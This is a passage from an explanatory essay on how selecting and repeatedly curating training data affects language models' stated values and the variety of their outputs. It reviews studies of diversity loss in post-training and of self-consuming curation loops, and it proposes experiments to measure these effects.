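Training on the random set would show what fine-tuning does without selection, and adding the worst-rated set would make small effects easier to see. Suppose writers are evenly split on an issue, and the quality of their answers has a correlation of only 0.1 with their opinion. If quality and opinion both follow bell curves, about 56 percent of the best-rated answers would be on the favored side, compared with about 44 percent of the worst-rated. Researchers could measure this gap in the data before training and then check whether the models' stances differed by more or less. A larger gap between the models would mean they had generalized beyond their examples.

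The researchers should remove blank or irrelevant responses from the worst human answers, so that they aren't just comparing answers with junk, and match the three sets for length. The comparison would then be fairer than Solaiman and Dennison's, whose control texts weren't answers to questions. Some prompts should have nothing to do with morality, such as requests for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, to test whether selecting good practical advice changes a model's views on immigration. The researchers should also give the finished models long tasks with opportunities to lie or cheat, to test their conduct as well as their stated opinions.

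They should then repeat the experiment with different groups of raters. If the model trained on the best-rated answers were more honest and considerate regardless of who rated them, this would be strong evidence that good examples teach good values. If its opinions shifted toward those of each new group, the model would be picking up the raters' tastes. If all three models ended up with the same values every time, developers could select for quality without worrying much about changing a model's values, but they would have to teach good values some other way.

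## Whether the lost variety was error or legitimate difference

Training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers without changing its average position. Researchers broadly agree that tuned models tend to give less varied answers than their base models. They disagree about how much that matters, because some variety is just error. If a base model gets a math problem wrong half the time, removing the wrong answers makes it less varied and more useful. But if people disagree about a question for good reasons, and the model used to express several of their views, reducing the variety removes views worth keeping.

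### An early comparison of methods

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They trained one version to imitate human-written summaries, then trained it further with reinforcement learning to produce a second. The reinforcement learning used a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. The third method, best-of-16, generated 16 summaries with the first version and kept the one that the same reward model scored highest.

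GPT-4 judged whether each method's summaries were better than human-written ones. Best-of-16 won most often, followed by reinforcement learning and then plain imitation. The order was the same for news articles, which were unlike the training posts. On a separate instruction-following test, reinforcement learning came first, and its lead over imitation was largest on the least familiar kind of instruction.

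When the models summarized each of 500 posts 16 times, reinforcement learning produced summaries that differed much less in wording and meaning than those from imitation. The researchers also compared single summaries of different posts to see whether a method made everything sound alike. By this measure, reinforcement learning was only slightly less varied than imitation, and best-of-16 was about as varied as imitation or more so. Choosing summaries with a reward model therefore didn't impose one style on everything. This comparison is weak evidence about variety among answers to the same prompt, where best-of-n should have its strongest effect.

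Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered both quality and variety. This fits the earlier point that a small KL divergence is weak evidence that a model has kept its variety. The study is also limited in scope, since early tests on longer answers to instructions found no meaningful differences in variety. It measured quality and variety separately, so it couldn't show how many of the lost summaries were bad.

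### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the loss stage by stage in Olmo 3. They tested 13 saved copies, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, programming, math, stories and contested questions. Each copy answered every prompt 16 times. Four measures then compared the answers:

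- how many different word sequences they contained
- how far apart they were in meaning, judged by a program that turns each text into a list of numbers
- how often they contradicted or implied one another
- how many effectively different answers there were among the 16

The table uses the second measure, averaged over all the tasks. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety.

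| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Direct-answer model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model was fine-tuned to imitate about 2.3 million answers from two teacher models. The direct-answer model started from that fine-tuned model and was then fine-tuned on examples from a broader set of sources. This left it with more variety than the reasoning model, so the broader data restored some of what the two teachers' answers had removed. Preference optimization then erased that advantage, leaving the two models with similar amounts of variety.

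The models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety but were much weaker. They solved between 50 and 61 percent of a set of school math problems, compared with 93 percent for the reasoning model and 80 percent for the direct-answer model. A judge model rated their stories about as good as the base model's, while it preferred the other two models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

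Most of the loss was in meaning. On creative writing prompts, the reasoning model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only wording would have suggested that training made the stories more varied.

Some of the largest losses were on questions where people's values differ. On prompts from PRISM, the collection of chatbot conversations, the reasoning model lost 78 percent of its variety of meaning, though this doesn't mean that 78 percent of the viewpoints disappeared. Its answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was expressing different stances or being inconsistent. The direct-answer model's answers agreed more often than they conflicted, which suggests that it lost variety in its positions as well as its phrasing.

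### Separating errors from real narrowing

For the six tasks whose answers a program could check, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. If variety also falls among the correct answers, the model has lost legitimate differences. The rest of the drop in overall variety comes from removing errors.

Suppose variety falls from 0.40 to 0.20 among all answers and from 0.30 to 0.15 among correct ones. Correct answers account for 0.15 of the 0.20 drop, so 75 percent of the lost variety was legitimate difference and 25 percent was error.

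The split depended heavily on the task. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about the form of its answer, 83.4 percent of the loss was real narrowing. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the figure was less than 10 percent. It was 38 percent on another programming test and between 57 and 64 percent on math.

A real loss of variety can have practical drawbacks even when each answer is right. One common way to improve accuracy is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. With 16 attempts at each school math problem, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the reasoning model's by only 0.4, partly because the reasoning model was already right 93 percent of the time and partly because its attempts were so similar. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the most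 frequent answer made every model less accurate because the models had converged on the misconceptions.

The same method can't separate error from legitimate difference in the variety lost on PRISM, because contested moral questions have no agreed correct answers. A judge model chose the tuned models' answers over the base model's in more than 80 percent of PRISM comparisons, so some of the lost variety was probably poor writing. To find out how much legitimate disagreement was also lost, researchers could discard incoherent and irrelevant answers and compare the stances of the rest.

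It is also hard to say what caused the losses, because Karouzos and colleagues studied existing models and didn't train new ones with one thing changed at a time. The two fine-tuning sets differed in their teachers, format and starting model. Other models, already post-trained themselves, wrote most of the answers in both sets. The 62 percent loss is therefore evidence about imitating a few models, and only indirectly about imitating the best-rated people.

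### Fine-tuning on answers nobody selected

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested fine-tuning on human answers that no rater had selected. The answers came from three large opinion surveys, two American and one international. The model received a survey question and a description of a group, such as people of a certain age, sex and region, and learned to predict how members of that group had answered.

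To measure variety, they calculated the probability that two independent answers to a question would match. If a group splits 50, 30 and 20 percent over three options, the probability is:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

If a model gives the same options 80, 15 and 5 percent of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.665. Dividing this by the group's 0.38 gives a ratio of 1.75. A ratio of 1 means the model varies as much as people do, and a higher ratio means it varies less. The ratio doesn't show whether the opinions are right, since a model that reversed the group's split to 20, 30 and 50 percent would also score 1.

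Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was closer to the human level of 1. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, all four had median ratios within 10 percent of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller training sets could move a model further from the human level. The fourth model's ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before coming back down as the training set grew.

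Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's variety can be from that of the people it imitates:

difference in matching probability ≤ √(KL divergence)

Ordinary imitation is designed to reduce this divergence, which is an average over the human answers. If it falls to 0.01 nats, the two matching probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. Fitting the data closely enough must therefore bring the model's variety close to that of the data.

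A second experiment used programs that people had written to solve coding problems. Two of the models started out more varied than the human programs and two less varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios toward 1. In this case the human examples included only programs that the problem website had accepted, so the models were approaching the variety of successful programs, which may be lower than that of everything people submitted.

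### What this implies about selection

Imitation doesn't seem to reduce variety by itself, then. With enough examples, a model becomes about as varied as its data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by fine-tuning models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal shares. Models trained on fewer topics wrote less varied stories.

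Selection can narrow the data, but so can using only a few writers, even if the developer keeps everything they write. The Olmo 3 results could come mostly from the choice of two teachers. Selection narrows opinion more when ratings depend more closely on the opinions expressed, as in the earlier example of raters who preferred neutral replies.

None of these studies trained one model on the best-rated answers from a group of people and another on a random selection of the same group's answers. The experiment proposed in the previous section would fill this gap if the researchers measured both the average and the spread of each model's stances.

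### Why reinforcement favors answers that were already likely

Reinforcement learning can reduce variety even when a checker rewards every correct answer equally. The checker can only reward answers the model produces, and the model rarely produces unlikely ones. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that the more probable of two correct answers is at least as likely to gain from training.

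Suppose a model solves a problem in a familiar way 30 percent of the time and in an unusual but correct way 1 percent of the time, and is otherwise wrong. In 16 attempts, the familiar solution has a 99.7 percent chance of appearing at least once, while the unusual one has only a 15 percent chance. If only the familiar solution appears and training gives it four times its old weight, the new probabilities are:

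- familiar solution: 1.20 ÷ 1.90 = 63 percent
- unusual solution: 0.01 ÷ 1.90 = 0.5 percent
- wrong answers: 0.69 ÷ 1.90 = 36 percent

The unusual solution is now half as common, although it was correct and nobody rated it badly. It is even less likely to appear in the next round.

Gai and colleagues also show that when training rewards every correct answer, each answer's probability rises in proportion to its original value. In the example, the familiar solution would go from 30 to 62 percent and the unusual one from 1 to 2 percent, so the ratio between them stays at 30 to 1. In this simplified case, variety among correct answers shrinks only because training misses the rare ones.

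One method corrects for this by giving correct answers a bonus that is larger the less likely the answer was. Typicality bias raises the original probability to a power above 1, while this bonus raises it to a power below 1. At a power of one half, the two solutions would end up at a ratio of 5.5 to 1. Wrong answers don't get the bonus, so it doesn't encourage unusual mistakes. In tests on math and number puzzles, the method improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

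How much variety reinforcement learning removes in practice depends on the model and the task. It removed only 7 percent of the variety in the Olmo 3 models that had no other post-training, and the reasoning model regained a little variety during reinforcement learning. But on school math problems, the direct-answer model lost variety equal to 37 percent of the base model's during reinforcement learning.

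### Similar answers from different companies

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from different companies often give similar answers. People may therefore be unable to recover the lost variety by using several models.

The researchers tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, such as writing a motto for a social media page. Each model answered each request 50 times. A program compared the meanings of the answers on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, scored 0.81.

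These figures exaggerate the problem if readers take high similarity to mean the same idea. Any two answers to one request will share a subject and probably a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8 for similarity. In one of the original tests, 61.2 percent of a model's answer pairs scored above 0.8, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

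Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some answers are very common. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. But people have used that metaphor since ancient Greece, and neither study measured how often people would choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

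More relevant evidence comes from another part of the original study, in which Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and other automatic judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good, and when people disagreed with one another. Some of this is unavoidable, since even a decent judge will have trouble ranking nearly tied answers. But training on such scores could still push a model toward one of several answers that people like equally.

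### Asking for several answers at once

The missing answers may still be in the model. Zhang and colleagues, who measured typicality bias, tried to bring them out with verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. The idea is that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while a good reply to a request for a distribution has to include less common ones.

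The table shows the average variety of meaning on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as single requests did. Much of the gain, especially for jokes, came just from asking for five answers. A judge model rated the poems about as good as before, and human raters also found them more varied.

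Zhang and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter model at different stages of training. After preference optimization, its poems had 23.8 percent of the base model's variety when the researchers asked for one poem at a time, and 66.8 percent when they used verbalized sampling.

This seems to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone. But they tested turning off the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which lowered accuracy on the harder tasks and left variety almost the same. Verbalized sampling instead changes the request. Both results make sense if training has made a few answers dominate ordinary requests without erasing the others. The earlier finding that tuned models retain a good deal of information about other people's opinions also supports this explanation.

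Even so, prompting restores only part of the variety. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several answers at once made tuned models' stories more varied, but still much less varied than the base models'. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to answer as a poet known for startling images, the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent. However, the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

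A prompt also affects only one conversation at a time. Models tend to reuse names for fictional characters, such as Elara and Elias, and a model writing one story has no record of the names it used in thousands of others. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, combined verbalized sampling with a program that keeps count of names. The model writes a story with blanks for the names and suggests five sets of names with probabilities, and the program favors sets with less common names. Across 20 models, the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3 to 0.4 percent. Simply banning the usual names made the models overuse new ones.

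### Fine-tuning on annotated text

Springer and colleagues tried to prevent the loss during training. A language model adds short tags to each passage of pretraining text, describing details such as its topic, setting and characters, and the new model learns to write these tags before the text. During fine-tuning, the example answers also have tags, but training corrects only the model's errors in the answers. The model can then learn how to write a good answer for a given set of tags without learning to prefer the tags in the fine-tuning data. When someone uses the model, it writes its own tags first and then an answer to match. Conditional training also adds labels to text, but its labels record a score instead of describing the content.

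The base version of a model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 8.56 on a measure of variety in stories. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score to 6.88, while the version with tags scored 8.30, closing about 85 percent of the gap. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was nearly identical, at 62.3 percent with tags and 62.4 percent without.

The method has to start in pretraining. When the researchers added tags only during fine-tuning, variety stayed close to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, so a developer can't simply apply the method to an existing model. The added variety isn't always welcome. One sample story begins "Once upon a time" and then jumps to a soaring crime rate and a decline in the medical field. The experiments measured variety in stories and chat answers but didn't check which moral or political positions the answers took, so it isn't known whether the method would also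 preserve disagreement about values.

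## What happens when selection is repeated

Most experiments so far involve a single round of selection. But developers often train a model on the best outputs of an earlier one, and people share their favorite AI-made text and pictures online, where later models learn from them. Critics of selection worry that a small shift in values or loss of variety could grow with each round. Others expect new human data and changing raters to keep these changes small.

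The image generator Midjourney shows how such a loop can form. It offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, includes only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from users' favorites. If people then share their favorites among that model's pictures, a new model trained on those learns from a second round of selection.

### A loop of picking and retraining

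Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, described this process mathematically. A model produces K answers, a person picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. The person's chance of picking answer x is exp(r(x)), where r is the reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all K answers. Better-liked answers win more often, but not every time. When K is large, each round gives:

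new p(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)) ÷ average of exp(r)

Each round of selection applies exponential weighting with β = 1. After t rounds, the total weight on x is exp(t × r(x)), so ten rounds of selection have the same effect as ideal preference optimization with β = 0.1.

If v = exp(r), the update is the same as reward-weighted regression with v as the reward, so each round raises the average of v by its variance divided by its average. The average can't rise above the v of the best answer, so the gains, and therefore the variance, must shrink to zero. The best answers never lose probability, so the variance can disappear only when only the best answers are left. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop ends in the same place even when people choose between only two answers, although it takes longer.

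In theory, the final model gives only the highest-reward answers, in the same proportions relative to one another as in the original model, so variety among equally good answers survives. But the proof assumes unlimited samples. If each round keeps 2,500 answers, a kind that makes up 1 in 1,000 has an 8 percent chance of not appearing, and the next model then has no example of it to learn from.

A slight preference takes many rounds to matter. Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer equally often, and people who see one of each pick the first kind 52 percent of the time. If people choose between two answers in every round, the first kind's share is only 53 percent after three rounds and takes about 55 rounds to reach 90 percent.

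### The friend who asks for a lie, continued

Stronger preferences take effect much faster. In the earlier example, raters kept the most polished tenth of people's replies to a friend who asked for a lie. Suppose a model trained on those replies writes new ones, and raters are still four times as likely to keep a frank and polite reply as either of the other kinds. In the last column, half of each round's training data comes from the original, unselected human replies.

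| Rounds of selection | Frank and polite | Frank and blunt | Agrees to lie | Agrees to lie, with half human data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 14% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 12.0% |

Without human data, the share of frank replies rises by 12 percentage points in the first round, less than 6 in the second and less than 2 in the third. The change slows because few lies are left. In the other version of the example, where the lies were smoother than the frank replies, the share of frank replies would fall by a larger amount in each of the three rounds, from 80 to 68, then 53, then 37 percent.

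The table assumes that the gap in polish between the kinds of reply stays the same. It could narrow, because the first round also keeps only the most polished blunt replies and lies.

If a model copies its data perfectly and the raters' standard never changes, keeping the top tenth twice is equivalent to keeping the top 1 percent once, and a third round brings it to the top 0.1 percent. Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, a trait with a correlation of 0.3 with the rating would have moved by a total of 0.53, 0.80 and 1.01 standard deviations after one, two and three rounds. It would keep at least 91 percent of its original variance however many rounds there were. The quantilizer's limit on harm loosens much faster, from 10 times the human level after one round to 100 times after two and 1,000 times after three.

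### Mixing in human data

In the table's last column, the share of lies levels off at about 12 percent because each round brings back some of what selection removed. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit. If there are K answers to choose from and unselected data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of every round's training set, there is a fixed limit on how many times as common any answer can become, however many rounds follow. With two answers and 80 percent unselected data, no answer can become more than 1.33 times as common as it was at the start. With four answers, as on Midjourney, the guarantee applies only if unselected data exceeds 75 percent. The example above shows that a smaller share can be enough in practice.

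They also tested the loop on small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and ships. In each round the model made 50,000 pictures, and a program kept 2,500 for training. In one test the reward was a classifier's confidence that it recognized the object, whatever the object was. Over the rounds, the ten kinds became increasingly unequal in number, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose. This is good evidence that repeated selection can increasingly skew a trait nobody meant to reward, but the trait here was the subject of a picture, which is very different from a moral or political view.

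### Raters who disagree

So far all raters have had the same taste. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, let the reward for each answer vary between people. Without unselected data, the loop still narrows to the few answers with the highest average exp(r) across raters. When K is large, this average can favor divisive answers. An answer that half the raters give a reward of 2 and the rest give 0 has an average exp(r) of 4.2, compared with 2.7 for an answer that everyone gives a reward of 1.

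Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful result in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* by choosing one taste at random each time and using it to pick the winner from a whole set of answers. If the answers one group likes become scarce, that group's picks all go to the few that remain, which makes them more common again. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the reward for each answer in a set varies independently, so this correction doesn't happen.

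For example, suppose 60 percent of raters want to ban cars from a town center and 40 percent don't, and each rater picks from a large set of answers. The update rule then gives these long-run results:

| How often raters pick their own side when they see one answer from each | Answers in favor | Answers against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 67% | 80% | 20% |
| 60% or less | 100% | 0% |

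The minority's view survives only if people on both sides have strong enough preferences. Falahati and colleagues found that how evenly the two sides share influence also matters. They repeated the picture experiment with two tastes, using a measure of variety on which ten equally common kinds of object would score 2.30. The model scored 1.10 when the two tastes had equal influence and 0.79 when the split was 40 to 60. At 30 to 70 it scored 0.04, about the same as with a single taste.

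A developer who combines everyone's ratings into one reward model loses this protection, because a single score then decides every pick. Selection in stages can also remove it. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues consider a developer who filters a model's outputs before the public chooses which to share. If the developer and the public have some favorites in common, only those survive. If they have none, the paper concludes that the public ends up choosing among the developer's favorites. This second conclusion is less secure, because if each round starts from whatever passed both filters, the weights the two filters give each answer multiply. The order of the filters then makes no difference, and an answer that both sides like fairly well can win.

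### Models that learn from each other

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's outputs as well as their own. For a single model whose raters reward exactly what the developer wants, more human-picked data raises the average reward in the long run, but with two models, more of this data can lower the average reward.

Conflicting tastes are one cause. The researchers trained two image models, one with simulated raters who liked warm colors and one with simulated raters who liked cool colors. Half of each model's data was real and half was picked outputs. Raising the picked share to 60 percent for the warm model improved its score when at most 30 percent of its generated data came from the cool model, but worsened it in a setting where more did.

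Feedback between the models can also cause harm when raters don't conflict. Suppose people's picks make a model's answers 1 point more accurate but also 10 words shorter. A second model learns from these answers, and the first model learns from the second. If each round of this passes back half of the previous round's shortening, the answers end up 20 words shorter (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on). If every 10 words lost in one round lowers accuracy by 0.75 points in the next, the total loss is 1.5 points, which is more than the 1 point gained from people's picks.

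Zhang, Wei and Zhang prove that the two models settle into a stable state if every round includes enough real data. Their test with small language models didn't show curation backfiring. One model summarized articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on the other's data. The models' scores on their own tasks hardly changed, probably because the training texts were so different from the test texts.

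### Repeated selection in practice

Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model on human preferences, collecting new comparisons along the way. For the third version, it used only answers from the version just before, and the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then addressed the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data.

The way a developer collects answers also affects how much variety is left for the next round. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. In ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning, the model simply tried each training problem four times. In a second method, based on verbalized sampling, it first listed different approaches and then tried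 each one. A third method, GROOT, had it draw up a tree of possible decisions and follow different branches. The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems of similar difficulty at least once in 64 attempts:

| Training data | After fine-tuning | After further reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Correct answers from ordinary sampling | 5.2% | 10.9% |
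| Correct answers from listed approaches | 17.5% | 16.0% |
| Correct answers from a tree of approaches | 15.5% | 18.0% |

Even a model trained only on incorrect answers from the listed approaches scored 14.8 percent. For these hard problems, a wider range of strategies seems to have been more useful than correct answers that mostly used the same one. However, Gurung and colleagues ran only one round of fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether the advantage would last through several. Reinforcement learning, a further stage of selection, slightly reduced the score of the model trained on listed approaches.

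### How well the assumptions fit

The theory describes what happens after unlimited rounds, but Llama 2 was trained for only five. After five rounds, a slight bias would barely show, but a strong one could already dominate. Developers also often build the next generation of a model on a newly pretrained base, so a shift carries over only if the new training data reflect it.

Fresh human data should slow compounding, as long as people haven't already selected it in the same direction. A web page that survives because readers liked it is human-written, but the proofs require unselected data. If automatic judges prefer model-written text, selection will also reduce the share of human writing in the mix.

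Raters change too, and this matters most when a loop has no unselected data. Zhao and colleagues prove that in such a loop, an arbitrarily small change in rewards can lead to a completely different set of final answers. Unselected data limits the effect. Changing every reward by up to 0.3 could turn an even choice between two answers into one of about 65 to 35. But with two answers to choose from and 80 percent unselected data, that change shifts the probability of any group of answers by at most 5 percentage points, no matter how many rounds follow.

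Biases that differ between groups of raters may partly cancel out. A bias shared by all raters, such as a liking for familiar text, would keep favoring the same kind of output. It could grow if people read so much AI-written text that its usual phrases become more familiar. In the earlier example of three equally good jokes, typicality bias raised the share of the most common one to 78 percent. If what raters found familiar shifted to match the new model's output, a second round would raise that share to 94 percent.

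### Measurements that would show compounding

Comparing one company's successive public models can't isolate the effect of repeated selection, because each release also changes the data, the model's size and the training methods. A better test would extend the earlier proposed experiment, which compares training on best-rated and random answers, to perhaps ten generations. In one series, each model would learn from the best-rated answers of the model before it. In another, it would learn from the same number of randomly chosen answers, to show how much change comes from chance and imperfect copying. Two more series would repeat these with the same amount of unselected human writing added to each round.

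The researchers should put the same value questions to every generation and record the full spread of stances as well as the average. If the best-rated series kept moving in one direction while the random series didn't, selection would be compounding. If the best-rated series moved once and then stopped, later rounds would be adding little. The researchers should also count how many different ideas appear in a fixed number of answers, and check whether rare ones return when human writing is added. A fixed panel should rate samples from every generation alongside the current raters, so that the researchers can distinguish changes in the models from changes in the raters.
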